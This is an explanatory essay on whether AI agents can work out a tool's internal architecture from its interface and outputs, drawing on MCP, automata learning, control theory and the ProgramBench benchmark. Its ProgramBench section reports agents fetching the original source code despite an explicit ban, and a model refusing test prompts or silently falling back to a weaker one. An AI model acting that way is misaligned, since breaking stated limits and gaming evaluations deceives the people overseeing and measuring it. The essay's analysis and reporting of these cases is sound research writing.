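# Whether an AI agent can infer a tool's internal architecture from its interface and outputs

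## What would an agent have to know to know how a tool is built?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps by choosing tools, writing their inputs and reading what they return. A tool is any program or service that the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or another model. Agents often comment on their tools, for instance in a work log or when a user asks why a result looks odd. Some of these comments are about a tool's architecture, meaning its parts, what each part does and how the parts connect.

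How reliable an agent's comment on how a tool is built can be depends on what the agent could have learned about the tool. An agent with white-box access can read the tool's code, its configuration, and the weights of any model inside it. An agent with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. An agent that calls a tool over a standard protocol normally has black-box access and sees only the tool's interface, which consists of a name, a description, a list of parameters, and replies and errors in a certain format.

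### What the agent sees

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a concrete example. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 as a common way to connect language models to outside programs, and major code editors and AI assistants have since adopted it (Dunkel, *DADL*, 2026). Stein counted 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 (*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, 2026).

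Under the protocol, the client, which is the program that hosts the model, requests a list of tools from a server, and the server returns a record for each one. The model reads these records. When it picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the model's arguments to the server and passes the reply back to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the current specification that covers this exchange, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. Its description is "Get current weather information for a location", and its one parameter is a city name or zip code. A call with "New York" returns a line of text that gives the temperature as 72°F and the conditions as partly cloudy.

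The agent can now use the tool, and it has one weather report. It does not know whether the server reads its own instruments, buys forecasts from a commercial provider, looks up values in a table that someone updates every hour, or asks another language model to write something plausible. The same record could describe any of these designs, and each could return the same line.

Model Context Protocol also allows a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, but these do not help much in working out how a tool is built. The output schema fixes the form of a reply, for example that temperature is a number in Celsius. The annotations are hints about effects: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. The project's blog post on annotations warns that these hints may be false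 because "[a]n untrusted server can lie" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Error messages give an agent a little more information about how a tool is built. The specification separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from execution errors, which occur while the tool is running and which the model can often fix. One sample execution error is for a departure date that is not in the future, and it includes the current date. An agent that receives it can tell that dates are checked, but not whether the check happens in the server's code, a database rule or a remote booking system.

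The specification has no field for response time. A client can time each call, but the model receives the measurement only if the client passes it on.

MCP has no dedicated field for describing how a tool is built. Dunkel, who proposes his own description format, notes that MCP standardises the interaction between client and tool but not the content of the catalogue. Developers can mention the design in a tool's description, and sometimes do. One sample tool on the specification page has the description "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner", which names a Google database product. But MCP has no built-in check that such a description is true.

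*OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of poorly documented tools, defines a tool as *t* = {*n*, *d*, *p*, *e*}: its name, documentation, parameters and executable function. What the model writes next depends on the user's request and on *n*, *d* and *p* for every available tool, but not on *e* directly. A tool's architecture is part of *e*, which the model observes only through the results of individual calls, *r* = *e*(arguments).

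Some agents can see some of a tool's code. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded which types of information 14 research datasets include in their documentation of 24,955 tools. All 14 give each tool's name and say what it does, and 13 give parameter names. Only five describe the return values, and five include snippets of the implementation. These are benchmark collections, so the proportions may differ for live servers.

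### Four kinds of claim

"How the tool works" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they assert. For the weather tool, in ascending order of strength:

1. Record: what the tool did on the inputs that the agent sent. "A call with New York returned 72°F."
2. Behaviour: what the tool does in general. "It returns the current temperature for any American city."
3. Components: which parts and algorithms produce that behaviour. "It queries a forecast service and stores the reply for a while."
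4. Identity: which specific product, model or parameter values are inside. "The forecasts come from the National Weather Service, and the stored copy expires after ten minutes."

Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish the claim at the next. For example, a record of a tool's outputs does not establish its general behaviour if the tool treats untried inputs differently. Hallinan and colleagues built chess tools with identical interfaces, each of which takes a board position and suggests a move. One of them plays at 2400 Elo, which is master strength, as long as at least 26 pieces besides the kings remain on the board. Below that number, it returns a random legal move. An agent that tested this tool on forty opening positions would get forty strong suggestions, but would be wrong to conclude that it plays well throughout the game.

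In their study, GPT-5 reviewed many stretches of play and described this same tool as suited to "simplified positions, especially endgames", where its moves are random. But GPT-5 saw only ten-move fragments in which several tools could take turns, and it had not designed experiments to test the effect of piece count.

An agent could know a tool's behaviour exactly and still not know its components, because different components can produce the same behaviour. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as "Search local files by name." In one version, the code indexes the whole disk before searching. In another, it runs the search and uploads the user's query to an outside server. A plain version would just search. Tools are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible sequence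 of inputs. All three versions return the same list of files, so they are equivalent as far as that list goes, though the differences matter a good deal to the disk's owner.

Identifying a tool's specific components is harder still. The search tools in Hallinan and colleagues' benchmark rely on an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model is Qwen-0.6B, each search retrieves five documents, and each snippet stops at 512 tokens (word fragments, the units in which language models read text). An agent that correctly worked out that the tools use embeddings would still have many candidate models to choose from. It could count five results per search, but this would not show how many documents the tool retrieved. A tool that fetched a hundred candidates and displayed the best five would give the same count.

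### A search tool and its rivals

In a hypothetical case, an agent has a tool with the signature `search(query, limit)`, which searches a shop's product pages and returns at most `limit` results. The tool's description is "Search the product catalogue." The agent sends 40 queries. It notices that a search for "sofa" returns pages that contain "couch" but not "sofa", and that a search for an exact product code, such as KX-4471, puts the page with that code first. Other synonyms and codes behave the same way. The agent then reports that the tool "combines keyword and embedding retrieval with a reranker".

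That sentence names three components. Keyword retrieval uses an index like the one at the back of a book, which lists the pages where each word occurs. The tool looks up the query's words and scores the pages it finds. This works well for product codes but badly for synonyms. Embedding retrieval converts the query and every page into lists of numbers and returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It handles synonyms well but can fail to distinguish codes that differ by a digit. A reranker is another model that compares each entry in a shortlist with the query more carefully and reorders the list. Engineers do combine the three, and the combination would explain what the agent saw.

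Other designs would account for it too.

| Design | Why "sofa" finds "couch" | Why the code comes first | Is the agent's report true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and embedding retrieval with a reranker | The two words have similar embeddings | The keyword index contains the code | Yes |
| Keyword index with synonym expansion | The tool adds "couch" to the query before the lookup | The keyword index contains the code | No; there are no embeddings and no reranker |
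| Embeddings with an exact-match boost | The two words have similar embeddings | The tool raises the score of any page that contains the exact query | Only as regards embeddings |
| Wrapper around another company's search service | The outside service handles it, by whatever method | The outside service handles it | Not of the tool; perhaps of the service behind it |

Wrappers are an ordinary way to build a tool under MCP. *From REST to MCP* (2025), a study of 116 official MCP servers, found that 88.6% rely wholly or partly on an existing REST web interface, and put the share that implement tools as bare wrappers at 92%. An agent trying to work out how a vendor's search tool is built should therefore consider from the start that the tool may forward the query to something else. In that case, it is also unclear what counts as "inside" the tool. If the agent infers a keyword index, embeddings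 and a reranker, and the outside service uses all three, the agent has correctly described a real system but attributed it to the wrong program.

The list extends beyond these four. Hallinan and colleagues note that search services may or may not use keywords, may run several searches in sequence without notifying the caller, and may use language models to direct the process.

The agent's evidence seems too thin to support its full report. The agent observed that a search for "sofa" returned pages about couches. From its 40 queries, it could fairly reasonably infer that the tool matches synonyms, though synonyms in rare product categories might fail. But the report also makes a claim about the tool's components. The reranker is the least supported part of that claim, because matches on synonyms and codes don't show whether a second model reordered the results. Only the order of the results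 could provide evidence of that, and the agent didn't compare orderings. More queries could distinguish between some of the possible designs, but the agent didn't choose its 40 with those designs in mind.

### Where the sentence could have come from

So far, we have assumed that the agent in the example based its report on its queries, but the report's wording does not show this. A report can have any of four sources, and what the reader may conclude depends on which one it came from.

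The agent might know how a tool is built because it has inspected the tool. Coding agents often work in a folder that contains the source code of the tools they call, and an agent that had opened the search module could write "combines keyword and embedding retrieval with a reranker" as a summary of the code. If the server runs the same code, reading it can directly support claims about components, and also claims about identity if the folder includes the configuration.

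The agent might have repeated the phrase from documentation such as a help page, in which case the claim is only as reliable as that page. Shi and colleagues measured how often tool descriptions are wrong, using a checker built on a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of servers had at least one. A further 11.3% of the tools had no description. The researchers checked 400 of the checker's verdicts by hand and overturned 13, so the flagged rate is probably roughly right. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code does. In a more extreme case, a tool described as providing local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. However, the checker tested whether descriptions match what tools do and what side effects they have. It could pass a description that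 names the wrong retrieval method if the search works as described, so the rate of false statements about architecture could be higher or lower than one in ten.

The record from the 40 test queries fits at least four designs, so testing alone did not establish how the tool is built, though a reader of the report would naturally assume from the queries that it did.

The last possibility is that the model is relying on expectations from its training data, which includes a great deal of technical writing about search. Keyword retrieval, embeddings and rerankers regularly appear together in that writing. A model could produce the sentence after two queries, or none, because it is a likely thing to write about a modern search tool. The sentence might still be correct, just as a guess that a stranger's car has four cylinders is often correct.

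Hallinan and colleagues also tested an earlier method in which GPT-5 tries out each tool and rewrites its documentation. For a chess tool set to a strength of 1200 Elo, the rewritten text makes an identity claim, mentioning "a shallow fixed-depth analysis (~2 plies)", where a ply is one move by one side. The correct description, which the researchers supply, gives the Elo rating but no depth. Elsewhere they refer to this group of tools as differing in search depth, so the number may be right. The rewritten text doesn't show whether GPT-5 found the number in something the tool returned, worked it out from weak moves, or drew on what it had read about how programmers make chess engines play badly.

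The agent's log can rule out some sources for its report. If no step opened the source code, the report did not come from inspection during that session, and if neither the tool's description nor any page the agent read mentions a reranker, it did not come from documentation. The remaining possibilities, testing and expectation, are harder to tell apart from the log, because an agent that expected a reranker from the start could have sent the same 40 queries and written the same report.

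## Why do matching outputs not settle a tool's design?

Programs with different parts can return the same replies to every possible sequence of queries, and in that case no query can tell them apart. Suppose the agent with the search tool had continued past 40 queries, sent every query the tool accepts in every possible order, and kept all the replies. It would know the tool's behaviour completely, but it still would not know whether the tool contains embeddings, a list of synonyms or a connection to another company's service. Sending too few queries to learn the behaviour is a separate problem, and solving it would not remove this limit.

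### Two machines that no test can separate

Computer scientists state this limit exactly with state machines. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states. When an input arrives, the machine returns an output and moves to a next state, which may be the same one. Two rules describe it: δ(*s*, *x*) is the next state when input *x* arrives in state *s*, and λ(*s*, *x*) is the output. From a starting state *s*₀, the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ produce the outputs *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ step by step:

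*y*ₖ = λ(*s*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) and *s*ₖ = δ(*s*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ)

Two machines that accept the same inputs are behaviourally equivalent if, from their starting states, they produce the same outputs for every finite sequence of inputs. The definition considers sequences rather than single inputs because a tool with memory may respond differently when it receives the same query again.

Take a tool that controls a lamp and accepts two inputs. `press` switches the lamp and returns "done". `look` returns "on" or "off" and changes nothing. Here are two ways to build it:

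```
Machine A (two states)

    OFF --press--> ON
     ^             |
     +----press----+

Machine B (three states)

    FRESH --press--> ON --press--> USED
                     ^              |
                     +----press-----+
```

In machine A, `look` returns "off" in the state OFF and "on" in the state ON. In machine B, it returns "on" in ON and "off" in both FRESH (the lamp has never been on) and USED (the lamp has been on and is now off again). Machine B therefore stores whether the lamp has ever been on, which machine A does not.

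No sequence of inputs can distinguish the two machines. A starts in OFF and B starts in FRESH, where `look` returns "off" from both and `press` takes both to ON. In ON, `look` returns "on" from both, and `press` takes A to OFF and B to USED. There, `look` returns "off" from both, and `press` takes both back to ON. No other pair of states can arise, so the outputs agree for every sequence of inputs.

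The argument covers infinitely many sequences with six checks, one for each input in each pair of states. But it starts from the full rules of both machines, so only someone with white-box access could carry it out. An outside tester would know only that the two lamps had agreed so far.

Testing can still establish a minimum number of states. FRESH and USED are equivalent states, and merging them turns machine B into machine A, the smallest machine with this behaviour. Every finite state machine has a smallest equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its states. A complete record of the lamp's behaviour would therefore show that the system has at least two states, since the reply to `look` depends on earlier presses. That rules out every design with no memory, but not designs that do more than the outputs require, and the extra activity can be what matters. Like machine B, the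 file search in Shi and colleagues' study that also uploads the user's query does more than its outputs require.

Even the smallest machine can be implemented with different components. An electrical relay, three lines of Python, a database row or a clerk with a notepad could each implement machine A.

### Hidden variables and hidden units

Engineers met the same limit in control theory, the mathematics of systems that respond to inputs over time, such as heating systems and aircraft. Here the hidden state is a list of numbers. The standard linear model is:

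*x*(*k*+1) = *A x*(*k*) + *B u*(*k*)
*y*(*k*) = *C x*(*k*)

At time step *k*, *u* is the input, *y* is the measured output and *x* is the internal state. *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of constants (matrices). If the state starts at zero, the output is:

*y*(*k*) = *CB u*(*k*−1) + *CAB u*(*k*−2) + *CA*²*B u*(*k*−3) + … + *CA*ᵏ⁻¹*B u*(0)

The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* affect the output only through the products *CB*, *CAB*, *CA*²*B* and so on. Rewriting the state *x* as *z* = *Tx*, where *T* is any invertible matrix, changes the three matrices to *TAT*⁻¹, *TB* and *CT*⁻¹. The *T*s cancel in every product, so the outputs stay the same.

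For example, suppose a system has a single state variable, with *A* = 0.5, *B* = 1 and *C* = 2. An input of 1 followed by zeros produces the outputs 0, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The outputs are the same if *B* = 2 and *C* = 1. An observer can recover *A*, the rate at which the effect of an input fades, and the product of *B* and *C*, but not *B* and *C* separately.

Rudolf Kalman worked out the general case in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963). A minimal realisation is a model that reproduces the input-output behaviour with the fewest possible state variables. Any two minimal realisations of the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates. Input-output behaviour gives no information about state variables that never affect the output. For example, the boiler in a heating system might also warm an outbuilding that has no thermometer and no effect on the house.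 The readings in the house would be the same whether the outbuilding held its heat for an hour or a week.

For someone who wants to know how a tool is built, leaving out a part is more serious than describing the same parts with different variables. One engineer may describe two rooms by their temperatures and another by the average and difference of those temperatures, and both are describing the same building. If an engineer leaves out the outbuilding, the description is missing part of what was built.

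Neural networks have both kinds of freedom. A network with one hidden layer of *m* units computes:

*f*(*x*) = *v*₁σ(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *v*ₘσ(*w*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ)

Each unit multiplies the input by its weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, applies a fixed function σ, and multiplies the result by *v*. The network then adds up the results from all its units. Swapping two units, along with their weights, changes the order of the sum but not its value, so ten units give the same output in any of their 3,628,800 possible orders. Many networks use a σ that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Their units can also be rescaled without changing the output. For example, 3·max(0, 2*x*) and 6·max(0, *x*) are the same function with different weights. A unit with *v* = 0 contributes nothing, so its other weights could have any values.

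Some theorems show that an observer can infer a system's internals from its behaviour, but they assume the observer already knows what kind of system it is. Héctor Sussmann's *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992) proves that, for a neural network with one hidden layer, hyperbolic tangent activation and no redundant units, behaviour determines the weights apart from the order of the units and some changes of sign. The observer must already know that the system is a network of this type, just as Kalman's result assumes a linear system. An agent with a search tool does not start with such knowledge and cannot get it from the outputs, because a quite different kind of program could return the same ones.

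### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block took this possibility to its extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was a version of Alan Turing's test, on which a system counts as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types. Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
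2. In principle, then, a team of programmers could list every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible throughout.
3. A machine could store this list. After each message from the judge, it would find a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and return the next line.
4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, so it would have the capacity that the test treats as intelligence.
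5. The machine is not intelligent. It only searches a list, and any thinking behind its replies was done by the programmers.
6. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

Philosophers have argued mostly about step 5. Someone who thinks intelligence consists in the right behaviour can accept the machine as an odd case of intelligence. But steps 1 to 4 are enough to show that matching outputs do not settle a tool's design. The machine with the list works differently inside from a person who thinks of each reply, whether or not we call the machine intelligent.

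The same argument applies to ordinary software. If a tool always returns the same output for the same history of inputs, accepts a finite set of possible inputs and limits the length of a session, a lookup table could return the same outputs. An agent therefore cannot prove from outputs alone that the tool parses queries, ranks candidates or plans a route, because the table would return those outputs without doing any of these.

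### What feasibility rules out

The table would be too large to build. A search box that accepts 40 characters, each from a set of 50, allows 50⁴⁰ queries, or about 10⁶⁸, while the Earth contains around 10⁵⁰ atoms. If the tool's replies also depend on earlier queries, the table needs an entry for every sequence of queries.

The best reply to this line of argument is that real tools have practical limits. They run on hardware that somebody pays for, they have to return something within a reasonable time, and somebody had to write them. Most of the systems that are equivalent on paper fail at least one of these conditions. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) makes the point precisely for storage. The list in Block's machine grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a machine that holds long conversations with modest storage must be doing something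 other than looking them up. Block had considered the objection from size and answered that he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely possible machine can refute. That seems fair as philosophy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is inside an actual tool. For that person, the reply from practical limits is largely right, and they can ignore astronomically large tables.

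However, the reply depends on information that the outputs do not contain. To rule out a design because it needs too much memory, an investigator must know roughly how much memory the tool has. A remote tool might run on a laptop or in a data centre, or it might pass the work to another service with its own resources. Ruling out a design because it is too slow requires a measured response time, which an MCP client may not pass on to the model, and some knowledge of what else could cause delay.

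The size argument also fails for tools with few possible inputs. The weather tool in the MCP specification takes a city name or a zip code. A table with one line of weather for each of the roughly forty thousand US zip codes would be an ordinary way to build such a tool, and it would take up a few megabytes.

An agent may also reject a design because it seems implausible. "Nobody would build it that way" is a claim about engineers, based on experience with other software. It is a prior, a degree of belief held before looking at the evidence from this tool. The prior may be very good, but an agent that uses it to settle on a design has relied partly on expectation, even if it reports only the queries.

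Feasibility also does little to distinguish the designs that people actually disagree about. The four search tools in the previous section's table all have ordinary designs, run fast enough and stay within computing budgets that would rule out wildly impractical designs.

The smallest state machine and the minimal realisation are each the simplest system that fits the outputs, so an agent might assume that a tool is about as simple as its behaviour requires. Whether this holds for real software is partly an empirical question, and a recent benchmark has relevant data.

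### Rebuilding 200 programs from the outside

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rebuild 200 open-source programs without seeing the source code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to the PHP interpreter, the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files, and the largest has about 2.7 million lines. Nearly all are written in Rust, Go, C or C++.

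Each agent received a working copy of the program and its user documentation. It could run the program on any input but could not read the file, because the researchers had made it execute-only. This stopped the agent from using a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code. The agent also had no internet access. It had to work out what the program did and then write a new one, using any language and internal structure it chose.

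The researchers scored the rebuilt programs with tests written by another agent, which could see the original source code. The tests check whether a rebuilt program matches the original's visible behaviour (what it prints, the exit code it returns and the files it creates), but not how its code is organised. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program, and the agents doing the rebuilding never saw them. On a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original code.

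Yang and colleagues cite the Church-Turing thesis to defend the free choice of programming language. If a program in one general-purpose language can produce some deterministic behaviour, so can a program in any other. They use this to argue that the tasks are possible, but it also means that behaviour alone cannot show which language the original is written in.

Nine models each attempted all 200 programs, for a total of 1,800 runs. To compare the structure of new and old code, the researchers kept the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. These runs cover 88 programs.

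| Median | Original programs | Agents' versions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Depth of folders | 2 | 1 |
| Functions, Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 |
| Functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 |
| Functions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 |
| Functions, GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 |

The four models in the table wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals contain, and the models' functions were longer on average. The originals' function counts vary from row to row because each model succeeded on a different set of programs. Across all 1,800 runs, including the unsuccessful ones, the agents used the original's language exactly half the time. They chose Python in 36% of runs, although almost none of the originals are in Python.

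The comparison shows that similar behaviour can come from very differently organised code. Anyone who took an agent's version as a picture of the original would usually be wrong about how the code is divided up, and often about the language. This does not show that the agents failed to infer the originals' design, because their instructions were to match behaviour, not to guess how the original was organised. A model that had correctly guessed that a program was 15 files of Rust could still have decided to write one file of Python.

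The evidence on simplicity is weaker than the table suggests. At the median, the originals are about 2.6 times as long as the agents' versions, which seems to count against the assumption that a tool is as simple as its behaviour requires. But a version that passes 75% of the tests may lack a good deal of the original's behaviour, and some of the original's extra code presumably produces that behaviour. The published comparison does not separate code the agents didn't need from code they should have written. Still, 85% of the versions were shorter than the originals, and missing features seem unlikely to explain all of that.

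Within a week of the paper's release, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's two lead authors, announced that GPT-5.5 had fully solved a first task at two different reasoning settings, writing a C program at one and a Python program at the other. A republished summary by SuanNi, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, identifies the task as cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters in the style of *The Matrix*. According to SuanNi, the model tried more than forty combinations of command-line options before it wrote the C version and ran a 27-step check before it wrote the Python one. The original cmatrix is in C, but someone who had only the test results for the two new programs could not tell which of them shares its language.

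Passing every test does not prove that the programs are equivalent, since the tests cover a finite set of inputs. The tests also do not measure speed or memory use, and Yang and colleagues point out that a program could pass while being orders of magnitude slower than the original. Python generally runs more slowly than C, so timing might well distinguish the two versions of cmatrix even when their printed output matches. The output itself sometimes reflects the method used, for example in the last digits of a long calculation. The researchers found only five programs out of 200 where such differences could plausibly affect the tests, and no tests that depended on them.

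Some of a program's structure may depend more on who wrote it than on what it does. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran ProgramBench with teams in which a lead agent hands out work to others. When they added more coding agents, the code was spread across more files, while scores stopped improving beyond four coding agents. The programs to be copied had not changed, so the number of files depended on the size of the team. Melvin Conway similarly argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that human organisations produce designs that mirror their lines of communication. If a search tool has separate modules for keywords and embeddings because two teams built them, its results need not reflect that history.

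### When the agent already knows the program

ProgramBench does not purely test working from the outside, because its programs are public and many are famous. According to the benchmark's FAQ (ProgramBench, 2026), the models "certainly" saw the source code in training. An agent that recognises jq could describe its architecture accurately from memory, without inferring it from the outputs.

The benchmark paper gives two reasons not to worry much that agents may remember the original source code. First, scores were close to zero, so any memory of the source was evidently not enough to rebuild it. Second, in one experiment the agents had to use a different language from the original, which should have hurt models that were reciting code. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did score lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the rest barely changed.

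The experiment is decent evidence against word-for-word recall, but weaker evidence against memory of a design. A programmer who remembers how jq parses a filter can write the same parser in Python, and perhaps a model can too. The low scores have started to rise.

In the May paper, no model fully solved any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of programs. On the ProgramBench leaderboard, by 11 May, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had fully solved one of 200 programs (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5%. Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations, later reported a score of 7.00%, third among 66 models, in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). This score appears to be for ProgramBench, and the stated margin of 1.81 points is consistent with that because it is the standard error for 14 passes in 200 pass-or-fail tasks.

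If that reading is right, even a leading model still fails to fully solve most of these programs. But as scores rise from near zero, they give less reason to think that memory cannot matter.

The name on a leaderboard may not identify the model that produced the outputs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its chart shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Professional testers could not readily tell from the outputs which model they were getting.

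Agents with internet access have also looked up a program's source code instead of inferring its design. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project it had been given, typically from the program's help text, and downloaded the source. Yang and colleagues later ran four models with internet access but explicitly banned them from looking up the source. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks as cheating for the three stronger models, and 1% for GPT 5 mini. These rates are rough because the judges often disagreed. An agent that looks up the source may describe the architecture very well, but its description comes from recognising a name in the help text and reading the code, and hardly at all from the program's behaviour.

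Without that shortcut, much of the work is finding out what the program does. Samway and colleagues found that worker agents were most cost-effective when they only explored the original program and planned. A lead agent that delegated only this stage scored as well as one that also delegated coding and checking, and it cost half as much.

An agent can still miss some of a tool's behavior when it explores. The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* claims that the tests for seqtk, a program for handling biological sequences, use two subcommands that the supplied documentation omits. This conflicts with the audit by Yang and colleagues, which found no tests of undocumented subcommands in any of the 200 tasks. The post also describes the extreme case of a program that behaves normally until it receives one particular string. A rebuilt version could match that program on every query the agent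 sent and still not be equivalent to it.

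## How much testing does it take to identify a hidden mechanism?

No finite number of tests can rule out every program that behaves differently from the real one. Edward Moore proved this for state machines in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). For any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in a longer one. The tester cannot know how much longer the experiment would need to be.

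The proof works by adding a counter to the tool. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 inputs to the lamp tool and stops. Somebody could build a second lamp that follows the same rules for its first 1,000 inputs and then returns "off" to every `look`. The second lamp needs about 2,000 states to keep count, while the original needs two, but 2,000 is still finite. Both lamps give the same 1,000 replies, and at most two more inputs would distinguish them. A longer experiment would detect this lamp, but not one that keeps following the original rules until after that experiment ends. If the agent can restart the tool between tests, the count only has to reach the length of the longest test.

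Ordinary software contains such counters. A service with an allowance of 1,000 free calls works normally on the thousandth call and refuses the next.

Moore also showed that a finite experiment can be enough if the tester knows the maximum number of states in advance. He assumed that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other, so the tester cannot get stuck. Later testing methods also rely on such a maximum.

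### Learning a machine with a teacher's help

Moore's identifying experiments are impractically long. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), needs far fewer steps but assumes a teacher who answers two types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks what the machine returns for a sequence of inputs from its starting state. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the proposed machine and the real one give different outputs. Angluin's algorithm learns machines that only accept or reject a sequence, but later researchers extended it to machines with other outputs.

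Take a small tool with an allowance of two calls. It accepts the inputs `call` and `renew`:

```
TWO LEFT --call: "ok"--> ONE LEFT --call: "ok"--> NONE LEFT

In NONE LEFT, call returns "refused" and changes nothing.
In every state, renew returns "done" and leads to TWO LEFT.
```

The learner knows the two inputs but not the states. It records the replies in an observation table, where each row is a history (inputs already sent to a fresh copy of the tool), each column is a follow-up, and each cell holds the last reply. If two histories have different rows, they must have left the tool in different states. The algorithm then runs as follows:

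1. The learner tries the follow-up `call` after an empty history, after `call` and after `renew`. The reply is "ok" each time.
2. All the rows match, so the learner proposes a machine with one state, in which `call` always returns "ok".
3. The teacher rejects it and gives the counterexample `call`, `call`, `call`, which ends in "refused".
4. The learner adds every ending of the counterexample as a column. The row for `call` now differs from the row for the empty history, which reveals a second state. Trying each input from there reveals a third, after `call`, `call`.
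5. One more input from any of the three states leads to a row that is already in the table. The learner proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher confirms it.

The final table is below. It omits the follow-up `renew`, which always returns "done".

| History | Then one `call` | Then two | Then three | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ok | ok | refused | TWO LEFT |
| `call` | ok | refused | refused | ONE LEFT |
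| `call`, `call` | refused | refused | refused | NONE LEFT |
| `renew` | ok | ok | refused | TWO LEFT |
| `call`, `renew` | ok | ok | refused | TWO LEFT |
| `call`, `call`, `call` | refused | refused | refused | NONE LEFT |
| `call`, `call`, `renew` | ok | ok | refused | TWO LEFT |

Step 4 follows a common variant, which *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) uses in its worked example. Angluin's original version adds the beginnings of the counterexample as rows and checks that histories with matching rows still match after one more input.

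For a machine with *n* states and *k* inputs, where the longest counterexample has length *c*, L* needs at most *n* equivalence queries and on the order of *k* · *c* · *n*² membership queries, according to the survey *Model Learning* (2019). For the allowance tool, *k* · *c* · *n*² is 54, and filling the table above takes only 15 different sequences. L* always ends with the smallest machine that has the right behaviour, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes in its overview. Given either of the two lamps, it would return the two-state version.

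### Testing without a teacher

An agent can make membership queries to a real tool by sending inputs and reading the replies, but it cannot make equivalence queries, because tools don't check complete descriptions of their own behaviour. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) calls answering equivalence queries the greatest challenge in using L* in practice. In the example, after three "ok" replies, the learner proposed a tool that never refuses a call, and only the teacher's counterexample corrected it. An agent with no teacher might have accepted that incorrect description.

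Researchers replace the teacher with conformance testing, which means running a set of test sequences and checking whether the tool's outputs match the hypothesis. By Moore's theorem, no finite set of tests can detect every machine that differs from the hypothesis, so the tester has to assume a maximum number of states, *m*.

The best-known way to choose the tests is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed independently in the 1970s. If a tool passes all the tests and has no more than *m* states, it must be behaviourally equivalent to the hypothesis. Each test has three parts:

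- a sequence that leads to one of the hypothesis's *n* states;
- a middle part, which runs through every possible word (sequence of inputs) up to length *m* − *n* + 1;
- a check on which state the tool has reached.

For the allowance tool, the sequence `call`, `call` is a sufficient check because it returns a different pair of replies from each state. If the tester assumes that the tool has at most three states, the middle part is either empty or a single input (`call` or `renew`), which makes nine tests. If the tester allows for up to eight states, the middle part can have up to six inputs, which makes 381 tests.

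The number of tests rises steeply with the number of inputs. The next table shows how many words of the full length *m* − *n* + 1 a tester must try from each state.

| Extra states (*m* − *n*) | 2 inputs | 8 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 100 |
| 5 | 64 | 262,144 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 8.6 billion | 100 billion |

At one test per second, a million tests take eleven and a half days, and that covers just one state of the hypothesis.

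*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) calls this exponential growth in testing "unavoidable". Suppose a tool works like a combination lock, with five extra states in a chain. The right input moves it one step along the chain, a wrong input sends it back to normal, and all its replies look normal until the sixth correct input in a row. With ten inputs to choose from, there are a million possible six-input sequences, and any sequence a tester skips might be the one that reveals the extra states.

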